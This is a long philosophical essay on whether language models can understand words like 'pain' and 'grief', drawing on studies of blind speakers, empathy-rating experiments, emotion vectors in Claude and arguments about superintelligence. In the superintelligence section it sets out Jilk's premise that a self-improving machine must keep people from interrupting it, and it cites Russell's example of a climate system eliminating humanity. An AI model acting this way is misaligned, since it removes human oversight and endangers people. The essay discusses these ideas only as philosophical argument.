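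Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have information about these aspects of a concept but don't use it spontaneously as people do. That seems right about what the models write, but less clearly right about their concepts, because companies train these models to give helpful answers, and a helpful answer about justice may well leave out how someone felt when a referee was unfair. Also, people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models were given English translations. Still, one would expect this sort of difference if people's associations came from their lives and the models' came from text, though the difference remains in current models, which have also been trained on many pictures.

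### How good is the analogy?

People born blind understand "red" without seeing it, but they have a great deal of other experience, so their case doesn't show that a text-only model can understand every word without experiencing anything. Blind people have peeled bananas, sat by fires and felt the sun on their skin, so they know the things that colour words describe. They also know what it is to perceive a quality of an object, and can think of colour as something eyes detect in the way that fingers detect texture. Hauptman and colleagues mention a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who already knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes.

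Colour words are still among the best for this comparison, because touch and hearing have no direct equivalent of colour. A blind person can feel the shape of a cup but not that it is blue. Their other senses let them learn about cups, and about people who care what colour their cups are.

Blind people also learn how to use colour words from other people. A blind adult choosing clothes can ask a friend whether a shirt goes with a pair of trousers, hear the friend laugh, and change the shirt. They have a reason to get colour words right, and someone corrects them when they don't. A model gets something like correction from human ratings, but it has no similar practical reason to get the words right. Blind people also manage with far less language. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Even with that much text, the model's judgements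 were only roughly similar, which suggests that blind people don't learn about colour from word patterns alone.

The studies of blind people therefore count against a strong version of the experience requirement, on which nobody understands a word without having experienced what it names. Blind people can explain why stop signs share a colour and cars do not, so it is hard to defend the strong version by denying that they understand "red". The studies don't count against a weaker version, on which a speaker must have experienced some things and can use them to build an idea of the rest. Only machines can test that version, because every human who learns a language has had some experience. But a text-only model is not a clear test, because the two sides disagree about whether a model that uses words well understands them. Ratings and colour wheels also don't show what a model's words refer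 to.

### From red to pain and grief

Even if text could teach a machine everything that a blind person knows about red, pain might be different. "Red" applies to tomatoes as well as to an experience, and a blind person can talk about the colour of tomatoes by relying on what sighted people say. "Pain" has no such object. Injury and pain can each occur without the other, and the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that anything that feels like pain is pain. A person who knew everything about pain except how it feels would not know the thing that the word names.

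People write about pain constantly, so a model could still learn that burns sting, that toothache throbs and that people in pain want it to stop. It might know more about such matters than most doctors. But we can't tell from the evidence about colour how much of the meaning of "pain" these facts cover, because blind speakers can talk about so much besides how colours look.

There is also no good comparison group. A few people are born unable to feel pain, but they know hunger, fear and disappointment, and could build an idea of pain from those. *Embodied language of emotions* asked blind, visually impaired and sighted people where in the body they feel different emotions, and the three groups' answers correlated with one another above 0.79. Estimates from word patterns in Italian text correlated with these groups' answers at only 0.29 to 0.40. The groups may have agreed because all the participants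 had bodies and emotions. But the text estimates came from a much simpler system than a modern language model, and a better one might close most of the gap.

Grief is less like a sensation than pain is. It involves missing a particular person, perhaps for years, and finding that ordinary habits no longer make sense. Many people use the word competently before anyone close to them has died, presumably by extending what they know from smaller losses, much as a blind person extends what they know from touch. A model trained only on text has learned from more descriptions of bereavement than anyone could read in a lifetime, but unless it has experiences nobody has detected, it has had no smaller losses from which to extend its understanding.

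## Empathy and shared human life: arguments and experiments

A woman whose father died last month stops at the end of his street and tells a friend, "I can't go back into that house." She has the key and could walk in, but her friend understands that she can't face it and offers to fetch the post for her. Perhaps he understands because he too has lived in a home, lost people and put off painful errands. If people understand one another's words because they share such experiences, a machine that has had none of them must miss something, however many descriptions of grief it was trained on.

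Philosophers disagree about what speakers must share to understand each other. It could be a set of practices, a world they both respond to, or a similar kind of mind.

### Slabs, lions and forms of life

Wittgenstein thought that words have uses only within activities. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he imagined a builder who calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant who brings the right stone. He called this mixture of speech and activity a language game, and the way of living around such games a form of life. The woman's "can't" is part of how people act around a death, which includes sparing one another certain errands. Someone who replied that the door was unlocked might know the dictionary definition of every word she used but would not understand what she was doing with them.

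Wittgenstein also remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. The remark is hard to use as evidence against machine understanding, because it concerns whether we would understand the lion and leaves open whether the lion would understand us. Currie's *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* takes up the corresponding question of whether people can empathize with chatbots. Just before the remark, Wittgenstein describes visitors to a country with strange traditions who have mastered the language but still do not understand the people. He apparently allowed that someone could know a language without understanding its speakers. A language model might likewise understand the woman's sentence without understanding her.

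*Expertise revisited I* (2016) interprets Wittgenstein's lion in a way that leaves more room for machines to understand language. It argues that the lion is hard to understand because most of its friends have lion-like bodies and interests. A group's form of life comes from its language and practices together, but an individual can come to understand it completely through immersion in the language alone. To recognise chairs, for example, you have to share the form of life of people who can sit, but you need not be able to sit yourself.

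The sociologist Harry Collins, who introduced this idea as "interactional expertise", tested it on himself. He had spent years talking to gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their physics. In 2006 he answered technical questions about their field, and most of the physicists who compared his answers with a specialist's could not tell which were his. But Collins already had an ordinary human life, and he learned by talking to people who could interrupt and correct him. A language model doesn't take part in the conversations it learns to predict. Training on human ratings is a little more like being corrected, so whether a model has had the immersion the theory requires is debatable.

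*Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that language models "do" language without understanding it. On this view, the models have captured a culture's practices, which resemble the restaurant script in Schank's program, and those practices ground the models' words. A defender of the models could ask what else the friend does when he offers to fetch the post. If the answer is that he also cares about the woman, the dispute is now about empathy rather than language.

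Machines might even develop practices of their own. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), artificial agents began with no words, conventions or shared history, and received rewards for succeeding at a task. They developed signals that they used consistently, with public standards of correctness, as part of a coordinated activity. The researchers conclude that this satisfies the criteria for a language game. But Wittgenstein distinguished following a rule from behaving as the rule requires, and consistent signals could result from either. The builder and assistant in his example of a language game presumably also have bodily needs and lives outside their work, and it is hard to see what in the agents' task corresponds to that.

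Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, excludes language models for another reason. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that asserting something commits you to it, so other people can ask for your reasons and hold you to what you said. If the friend promises to fetch the post and forgets, the woman can reproach him and trust him less next time. Fenoglio argues that only the human does any of this in a conversation with a language model. The human decides whether the output is correct, bears the responsibility for using it, and determines what it counts as. A more capable model would be in the same position, because this kind of standing is not an ability that a test could detect. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system this standing.

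Fenoglio may be right about promises, but it is less clear that his point has much to do with comprehension, and he himself treats the question of whether models understand as secondary. A small child can understand that someone is too sad to enter a house, although nobody holds small children to their commitments. And if a legislature made a chatbot answerable for its statements, we would not expect it to understand the woman's sentence any better.

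### Two people looking at one house

Davidson, who invented Swampman, argued that a creature needs to interact with another creature to have thoughts about anything. Suppose a small child says "house" whenever she faces one. The house causes her response, but so do the light it reflects and the pattern on her retinas. Her response alone does not show which of these the word is about. If a parent looks at the house too, each of them responds to it and to the other's response. Different light reaches their eyes, but the causes of both responses, traced backwards, meet at the house. Davidson called this triangulation.

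The second person also lets the child discover a mistake. If she says "house" in front of a barn and her parent disagrees, she can learn that something may look like a house to her without being one. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, explains that for Davidson language and thought are essentially public, and that nobody can have either without the concept of objectivity, roughly the idea that things are a certain way regardless of what anyone thinks.

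On the street, the friend can tell which house the woman means by looking where she looks, and she can shake her head if he looks at the wrong one. A model that receives only her typed words gets neither cue. Davidson made a related objection to Turing's test in 1990, arguing that an interrogator who sees only text cannot observe how a machine's words are connected to things, and so cannot tell what, if anything, the machine means by them.

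This excludes fewer machines than it used to. Many systems accept photographs, so the woman could send a picture of the street, object if the system described the wrong house, and get a description of the right one. The two would then be responding to the same house and to each other, although the system would have only a picture of the house.

Davidson thought that even the full pattern was not enough for thought. Two lionesses hunting a gazelle respond to the gazelle and to each other, but they probably lack the idea that one of them could be mistaken about it. A system that apologises and says it was describing the house next door behaves as if it has that idea. Good answers to false-belief stories are further, though not conclusive, evidence that it does.

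The need for a second person is also debatable. A goat that jumps for a ledge and misses seems to discover its mistake on its own, though Davidson would deny that it learns it had a false belief. Selection theories of meaning offer another way to determine which of several causes an internal state is about, based on training and without a second person. If either alternative works, a machine doesn't need triangulation.

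### Imagining her position or working it out

The friend may also rely on having a mind like the woman's. *Simulation Theory*, an encyclopedia article, contrasts two accounts of how people know what others think and feel. According to theory theory, we use an informal psychological theory to infer people's mental states from their behaviour and circumstances. According to simulation theory, we try to reproduce the other person's state in our own mind. This is also called "empathy", in the sense of putting yourself in someone else's shoes.

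If the friend simulates, he imagines opening the door himself. He pictures his own father's coat on its hook and notices that he wants to leave. He attributes the same reluctance to the woman and concludes that "can't" means "can't bear to" and that she would probably welcome someone else going in. He doesn't need to know any general facts about grief.

If he uses a theory, he might reason as follows, with invented numbers. Of the people who say this, 50% are grieving, 30% are afraid of someone in the house, and 20% live in a structurally unsafe house. The woman adds that "his coat is still in the hall". Perhaps 30% of the grieving people would say something like that, 10% of the frightened ones, and 1% of those in unsafe houses. He multiplies each pair of figures to get 0.15, 0.03 and 0.002, which add up to 0.182. The probability that she is grieving is therefore 0.15 / 0.182, or about 82%,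 and the probability that she is afraid of someone in the house is about 16%.

A machine could do this calculation without imagining anything, and it would settle on the same interpretation as the friend. If he did not know her well, the machine might do better, because someone absorbed in imagining his own bereavement could overlook the 16% chance that she is afraid of a man who still lives there. But simulation may supply details that nobody has put into a theory, such as how the kitchen would smell.

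Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues in *Sympathetic Minds* that people depend on simulation to understand one another because brains are too complicated to figure out from scratch. Each of us has a brain very like everyone else's, so we can make ours behave similarly and see what happens. *Empathic inference*, a glossary entry on the website LessWrong, adds that this takes far less work than modelling a brain as a physical system, but doesn't explain why people react as they do. Yudkowsky distinguishes this kind of simulation from sympathy, which is hurting when someone else hurts. He suggests that sympathy evolved because it leads creatures to help their relatives and allies.

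In his view, an AI would need neither. It could model the woman directly, as it might model anything else, and predict that she will cry without entering a state like hers. His example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It smiles at people when that is useful, and treats them as complicated devices with levers. If such a machine is possible, knowing accurately what people feel does not require sharing their feelings, and it does not produce kindness towards them.

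Yudkowsky was describing a machine that calculates which action best serves its goal, but a language model gets its abilities from being trained to continue text written by people in all kinds of emotional states. That training might produce a theory of grief, something more like an impersonation of a grieving person, or a mixture. LessWrong warns against predicting what an AI will do by imagining yourself in its place. This is good advice, but it also applies to people who picture the AI as a cold calculator because they imagine they would be like that without emotions.

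### Does the listener have to feel anything?

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what another person feels, from affective empathy, feeling a matching emotion in response. Many add concern for the person and a wish to help as a third component. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) hold that AI has no emotional experience, so it cannot share anyone's feelings and has no genuine motivation to relieve suffering.

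The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argued in 2022 that this is an obstacle in principle to empathic AI in medicine. In outline, their argument is:

1. A doctor's empathy depends on being emotionally moved by the patient, which guides what the doctor notices and asks about.
2. Only a being that experiences emotions can be moved in this way.
3. AI systems do not experience emotions.
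4. Therefore AI systems cannot have the empathy that patients need from doctors.

The first premise connects empathy with comprehension. Perhaps the friend notices the woman's hand tighten around the key only because he feels uneasy himself, and he would have misunderstood her if he hadn't noticed. But if emotion contributes by directing attention, something else might direct it to the same places. The third premise is widely accepted, but as with pain, nobody has a way to check it.

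Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, objects instead that an AI gives up nothing by responding, so its response does not show that the recipient has any special importance. The friend has only one afternoon and chooses to spend it on the woman, while a chatbot can give the same attention to a million people at once. This seems to explain much of what people want from empathy, but it is not evidence that the chatbot has misunderstood anyone.

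Someone who thinks a machine can understand the woman's sentence may therefore reply that cognitive empathy is enough. A swindler might look for recently bereaved people and offer them low prices for their parents' houses. He knows exactly what the woman means by "can't", which is why he approaches her. He feels nothing for her, but he understands the sentence as well as her friend does.

The example of the swindler shows that you can understand a speaker without feeling anything for her at the time. But the swindler has presumably been sad or frightened himself, so the example doesn't show that a being that had never felt anything could understand her. It is therefore compatible with the weaker version of the experience requirement, which is only that the listener must have some experiences to build on.

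Chen and colleagues usefully suggest that "understanding" may mean something different when applied to a person than when applied to a programming language. English lies somewhere between the two. One could reasonably hold that affective empathy is part of understanding the woman, but that understanding her sentence requires only an accurate idea of what she feels and what she is asking for.

### How people rate empathic replies

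Most experiments on machine empathy set these questions aside and study the recipient. *In praise of empathic AI*, whose authors had disagreed in the past about what empathy is, explicitly declines to debate whether a language model can have it. The paper examines how people respond to expressions of empathy, "real or otherwise".

An early and influential study compared doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to medical questions posted on Reddit. Health professionals who did not know which was which preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and judged its replies more empathetic. The chatbot's replies were also much longer, and the doctors presumably wrote theirs in between other work.

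*AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, reports an experiment in which participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply written by either a person or an AI. The researchers also varied the label, so that some participants believed a human had written an AI's reply, and others believed the reverse. AI-written replies made participants feel more heard, understood and connected to the responder than human-written ones did, and participants also rated them as more accurate. But participants gave lower ratings to replies labelled as AI, whether a person or an AI had written them. When the labels were true, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and participants felt about equally heard by people and AI.

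Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared AI with stronger human responders. They wrote ten short accounts of personal experiences, half of them happy, and had GPT-4 and people reply to each. In the first two studies, the human replies came from five online participants whom a panel of students and research assistants had picked as the best of ten. In the other two, they came from trained volunteers at a crisis helpline in Toronto. Across the four studies, 556 people compared the replies.

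| Study | Raters | Human replies from | Did raters know who wrote each reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Selected online participants | No |
| 2 | 197 | Selected online participants | About half did |
| 3 | 247 | Crisis volunteers | About half did |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis volunteers | Yes |

In all four studies, raters found the AI's replies more compassionate and preferred them. Impressively, this held against crisis volunteers and when raters knew the source. However, the experiment tested a single written reply, while the volunteers are trained to talk to callers by phone, where they can pause, listen and ask another question.

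Rubin, Li and colleagues tested the effect of the label alone in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) by using only AI-generated replies and telling some people that a human had written them. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human had written them. People also rated the supposedly human replies lower the more they suspected that the author had used AI.

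*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* estimates the size of such an effect. In its first study, 1,050 people read medical advice attributed to a human doctor, an AI or both. Advice attributed to a doctor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy than advice attributed to an AI (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person in the human-label group would give a higher rating than one in the AI-label group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Advice attributed to a human working with AI scored no higher than advice attributed to AI alone. The label had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand.

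Earlier experiments had assigned people a source of empathy, so Wenger and colleagues let participants choose. In one scenario, participants imagined going to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", received a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. The first three studies had 152, 196 and 195 participants. In the fourth, people sought replies about their own experiences. According to *The AI empathy paradox*, people chose a human reply 57% to 62% of the time across the four studies, but they rated the AI's replies higher in quality and felt more heard after reading them.

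They also judged that more effort had gone into the AI's replies. This result is odd if, as Perry argues, people value empathy partly because giving it takes effort. Perhaps participants inferred effort from the length or detail of a reply even when they knew a computer had written it in seconds. Their initial preference for the human deck fits Perry's argument better.

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reaches much the same conclusions. People rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but they rate the same text lower if they think an AI wrote it. They still tend to prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it.

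### What the ratings measure

None of these ratings directly measures whether the writer of a reply understood anyone. In Rubin's experiments, the same AI wrote every reply, so its understanding, if any, was the same under both labels, yet the ratings changed with the label. A low rating for a reply labelled as AI-written therefore does not show that its writer failed to understand.

High ratings are no better as evidence. In Wenger's first three studies, people and ChatGPT had written all the replies before the participants arrived, and the participants only imagined the situation. Words written in advance can make a reader feel connected, as a well-chosen sympathy card can. But participants who strongly agreed that they felt connected to the responder cannot have felt that way because the responder, human or machine, had understood them in particular.

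The questions researchers ask also matter. In the last of their studies, Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured how responsive a reply seemed. A reply scored higher if it appeared to paraphrase the experience, ask about it, agree with the person or express concern. An understanding listener often does these things, but ELIZA did the first two by rearranging people's own sentences.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched triangles and a circle move and described pursuit, conflict and fear. Cappelen and Dever had suggested that language models differ from ELIZA because the impression of talking to someone survives a long conversation.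 Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might just produce a stronger illusion. They accept that some attributions to machines may still be correct, depending on the evidence about the particular capacity.

The accuracy ratings in Yin's experiment are closer to what we want, because participants knew their own situations and could tell whether a reply fitted. But a vague reply can seem accurate to nearly everyone, as horoscopes do. A stricter experiment would ask the woman privately what she meant by her sentence and what she was feeling, and then ask her friend, a stranger and a model the same questions about her. The researchers could then change one detail, such as whether her father had been kind to her, and see whether the interpretations changed as they should. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher James Woodward's idea that grasping how things are connected means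 being able to say what would happen if something were different. This experiment would measure cognitive empathy on the ability account, whether or not anybody liked the replies.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

On the model account, we also need to know whether a system represents the woman's grief or only produces phrases that suit it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal vectors as it processed the stories and calculated, for each emotion e,

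vₑ = (average vector for stories about e) − (average vector for all the emotions)

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. Because the model wrote the stories, the vectors might have reflected only how it writes stories. The researchers therefore checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents and found that each was most active in passages that illustrated the corresponding emotion.

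The researchers also tested messages that implied an emotion without naming it. In one, a person wrote that their dog had died that morning after fourteen years and they didn't know what to do with its things. The vector for "sad" was active before the model began its reply. In another, someone wrote that they had taken Tylenol for back pain. Changing only the number in the message, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, changed the activity of the emotion vectors. A system that merely associated emotional words with one another would have had few emotional words to use in either case.

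To find out whether the vectors affect what the model does, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every two of them, in both orders, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. From the answers they gave each activity an Elo score, as chess federations do for players. The more an activity activated the vector for "blissful", the higher it tended to score (a correlation of 0.71), while for "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. They then used steering to add an emotion vector while the model processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, two activities that had been evenly matched would then divide

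1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) ≈ 0.77

so the steered one would win 77% of the time. Adding "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points, which would reduce an even chance to about 15%.

These were strong interventions, with an added vector half as long as the model's typical internal vector at that point. Steering can also damage a model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed a model's internal states towards joy or anger, and three raters who did not know which was which all agreed on the direction. The joyful text was fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. More reassuringly, the sizes of the steering effects in Claude across 35 emotions correlated strongly (0.85) with those predicted from the unsteered model's preferences.

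This is good evidence that Claude has concepts of emotions that it applies to new situations, and so that it has at least part of cognitive empathy on the model account. It also makes the contrast between theory and simulation less clear. The same vectors respond to a person who is sad in a story and to situations that would sadden the character the model is playing, and they push that character's behaviour in the direction the emotion would push a human's. This is a little like the friend using his own reluctance to understand the woman's. But a theory would also use a general concept of sadness that applies both to oneself and to others, so the overlap does not prove that the model simulates anyone.

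Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply subjective experience. Affective empathy requires a matching feeling, so these results leave open whether Claude has affective empathy. The researchers also found no evidence that Claude's assistant character has an emotional state that persists in the network's activity. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the words at hand, and the model tracks a character's feelings by using earlier parts of the conversation. The woman's grief, by contrast, continues while she is thinking about something else, and she may not be able to open the door for months.

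## What can be inferred about a superintelligence

Nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence, as researchers can on Claude, so any claim about how it would understand language is an inference from present systems, from people, or from general principles about what the system would have to do. If Searle's argument is sound, capability is irrelevant to understanding and none of these inferences matters. Most of them concern what a superintelligence could do and what it would represent, so they bear mainly on the ability and model accounts.

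### Would it need human concepts?

In 1965 I. J. Good pointed out that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design an improved successor, which could design another, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Jilk (2017) argues in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* that no machine could keep this process going without something functionally close to the human ability to use concepts and language.

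He calls this ability a conceptual-linguistic faculty. It combines words, which are separate symbols, with what he calls semantic contents, which are graded, overlap with one another and develop through perceiving and acting. Words and contents can activate each other. Someone who walks past a bank may think of the word "bank", then of money, then of the smell of an old marble lobby. They may then remember that they need to move money to pay the mortgage, and picture themselves logging in to do it. People can also reason with words while barely activating the contents.

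The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To keep an intelligence explosion going, a machine must design better successors without human help and prevent people from interrupting it.
2. Designing successors takes a great deal of knowledge about physics, materials and manufacturing, which people have recorded mostly in words and diagrams.
3. Preventing interruption means predicting what people want and how they plan, and people plan using human concepts.
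4. A machine can't use that knowledge or make those predictions without a conceptual-linguistic faculty.
5. Therefore a machine that sustains an intelligence explosion must have such a faculty.

Jilk supports the fourth step with the example of a machine trying to use what physicists have written about the speed of light. The machine would have to connect "light" with the sun, lightning and fire, generalise beyond those examples, recognise the instruments that produce and detect light, and separate physicists' uses of the word from poets'. If programmers typed in the value for the speed of light, the same difficulty would come up with the next term in the equation.

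A machine without the faculty might instead rediscover everything for itself. People took about 100,000 years to go from having the necessary mental capacities to being close to building artificial intelligence. Jilk expects a machine to be faster, but it would have to work out by trial and error how objects move, how to refine minerals and how to make transistors, without knowing in advance that it needed transistors. He thinks this would be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion, although he can't rule out a lucky shortcut.

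This argument about function is fairly convincing, but its scope is narrower than it may seem. It doesn't apply if people build a superintelligence directly, and Jilk does not claim that every superintelligence must have the faculty. A machine could also use the faculty as one module among several and do most of its thinking in some other way. Jilk makes no assumption about consciousness, even when he argues that the machine would develop a concept of itself.

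His definition also requires semantic contents to come from perception and movement, but the argument doesn't seem to need this. If a machine learned enough from text to design a working laser, it would have used human knowledge, wherever its semantic contents came from.

In 2017 Jilk thought that no artificial system had such a faculty, and he complained that the symbols in deep learning systems did not interact and were linked to their contents in only one direction. Language models now have parts of what he described. Their vector for "bat" changes with the surrounding words, and Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to both pictures and text and can also change what the model writes. Optimisation can evidently produce some of the faculty. It is harder to say whether it can produce all of it, since Jilk would also want to see a system flexibly apply what it learned from language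 in the physical world.

### Could it lack common sense?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system, given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decided to reduce the human population to zero. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) argues that this example is incoherent because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom and social skills", but Russell's machine lacks the common sense to recognize that people didn't want it to eliminate them.

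Melanie Mitchell argues that human intelligence is a single integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. Even our biases may be part of what makes us generally intelligent. A generally intelligent machine would then need something similar, and would develop its goals through living in human society. She admits, "I can't prove it." Her later essay *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) supports the idea with research on embodied cognition, which suggests that abstract thought relies on the brain's systems for perception and movement.

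If Mitchell is right, a superintelligence would understand language very much as people do, perhaps with some of the accompanying feelings. But her evidence comes from people, so it shows only that these attributes occur together in one species with one evolutionary history. A system with a different history might have some of them without the others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call AI "strange" because it combines superhuman performance on some tasks with surprising failures on others, sometimes within the same subject. They take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and they doubt that any single quantity underlies it. An IQ score may indicate a person's other abilities, for example, but language models can score above the human average without having the abilities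 that usually go with such a score. On their view, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at something that seems obvious to us, and such a failure wouldn't by itself show that a system lacked outstanding general intelligence.

A superintelligence would by definition outperform people in practically every domain, but common sense may not be a single domain. A machine could negotiate better than any diplomat and still occasionally be wrong about something every child knows.

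Mitchell also cites Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered "perhaps not", because a person can't use the calculations in their own neurons to add up a grocery bill. This was a good guess, since Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating, even though its hardware does an enormous number of multiplications every second. However, engineers can give a language model a calculator, so a generally capable system doesn't have to be slow at arithmetic.

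In a later interview for WBUR's *Brainwaves*, Mitchell said that what language models do is "very different from what humans do". This makes her earlier position harder to defend. If systems so unlike us keep improving across more and more domains, it becomes less likely that general intelligence requires a humanlike mind. She could reply that their remaining failures show they are not yet generally intelligent. That reply will become less persuasive if the failures disappear, but nobody can refute it until a system has hardly any left.

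### Predicting everything people write

What people write depends on what they have seen and what they believe, want and feel. If training continued until a network predicted human text as well as possible, the network would therefore have to take all of this into account.

"As well as possible" has an exact meaning. Suppose that, at a certain point in a widow's diary, the words "I laid the table for" would be followed by "two" 70% of the time and by "one" 30% of the time. A network that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.693. The lowest possible average is

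−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.611

and a network can reach it only by giving exactly 70% and 30%. In general, if p stands for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the network's,

average loss = −Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no predictor can remove. The second is the loss added by having the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when q equals p. So a perfect predictor would still often be unsure which word came next, but its probabilities would always be correct.

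To assign the right probabilities in the diary, the network must respond to whatever affects how likely the widow is to lay a second place, such as how recently her husband died or whether she is expecting a visitor. It must also distinguish a real widow from a novelist who invents one and from a student who summarises the novel. In this sense, perfect prediction requires a model of what causes people to write as they do, including their minds.

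Predicting text can require more than its writer knew how to do. Someone might multiply 43 by 47 and then write "2,021 = 43 × 47". To predict what follows the equals sign, a network must factorise 2,021. No one knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer when the factors are hundreds of digits long. A perfect predictor would therefore be superhuman in some respects, although it would output the kind of text people write, including their mistakes.

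No real network reaches this limit, however, and a low loss doesn't show that a network has learned any particular thing about people. Suppose that grief affects one token in 10,000, and that a good model of grief would reduce the loss on those tokens by 1. The average loss would fall by 0.0001. A network might reduce its loss more by learning how people format addresses. The argument also doesn't show how a network arrives at the right probabilities. In principle, Block's table could produce them without modelling anybody. A real network needs something far more compact, but that could be a mixture of general principles and local rules, like the mixture researchers have found in current models.

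Mitchell and Krakauer raise the related possibility that any test for a system of this size will contain statistical correlations complex enough to allow near-perfect performance without humanlike understanding. They also ask whether those correlations should still be called "spurious". If a correlation gave the right odds in every passage anyone might write, it would be strange to call it a shortcut, because the network would have learned something true about how people write, whether or not it had human concepts.

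Perfect prediction doesn't require the network to feel anything either. The network has to represent how grief changes what the widow writes, but it might do this without grieving, just as a person may predict someone's behaviour without simulating their feelings. If consciousness depends only on the right pattern of cause and effect, a detailed enough model of a grieving mind might itself grieve. But the network has to capture only the parts of that pattern that affect the text. Whether those parts are enough for grief depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and low loss is not evidence for any of them.

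### Do capable systems end up with the same concepts?

A perfect predictor of human text would need to represent human concepts in some form, but a superintelligence might not learn mainly by predicting human text. It would still probably share our concepts if capable systems of all kinds tended to arrive at the same ones.

The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect a superintelligence to share human concepts. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. The exact positions of the air molecules in a tyre don't matter to the driver, for example, but the pressure does. Very different minds would therefore find the concept of pressure useful. If the same is true of trees and grief, a machine and a person would form similar concepts of them because of how the world is structured. This is easier to believe about trees than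 about promises, which exist only because people make them. But a machine that dealt with people would have good reason to learn about promises too.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if the networks have different designs or one processes text and another pictures. On this view, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks are approaching a shared statistical model of the world that produced their data. The name refers to Plato's theory that a more fundamental reality lies behind what we perceive.

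Researchers can't compare two networks' vectors number by number, because the same position may mean different things in each. Instead, they compare which items the two networks treat as similar. One method lists the k nearest neighbours of each item i in each network and measures how far the lists overlap:

overlap = average over i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

Suppose k is 3. If the nearest neighbours of "tiger" are "lion", "leopard" and "cat" in one network, and "lion", "cat" and "zebra" in the other, the overlap for "tiger" is two-thirds. Another method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once:

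CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between items i and j in the first network, adjusted for average similarity, and Lᵢⱼ is the same measure for the second. A score of 1 means the two sets of similarities are proportional.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and counts similarities between networks and the human brain as part of it. It adds that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

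Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, question how much of this convergence is real. If researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the highest score, two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score, while two 80-layer networks give 6,400. Larger networks could therefore look more alike by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to see what scores chance alone would produce. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the upward trend in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared after this correction, while the trend in neighbour overlap remained. Larger networks were increasingly likely to place the same items near each other, such as lions near tigers, but the distances between those items did not become much more similar across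 networks.

The correction may have gone too far. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the highest score among many layers can itself make a trend in CKA disappear. They conclude that it is still unclear whether networks converge on the same overall arrangement. They also note that neighbour overlap, the usual evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, is a much weaker kind of agreement than the hypothesis claims.

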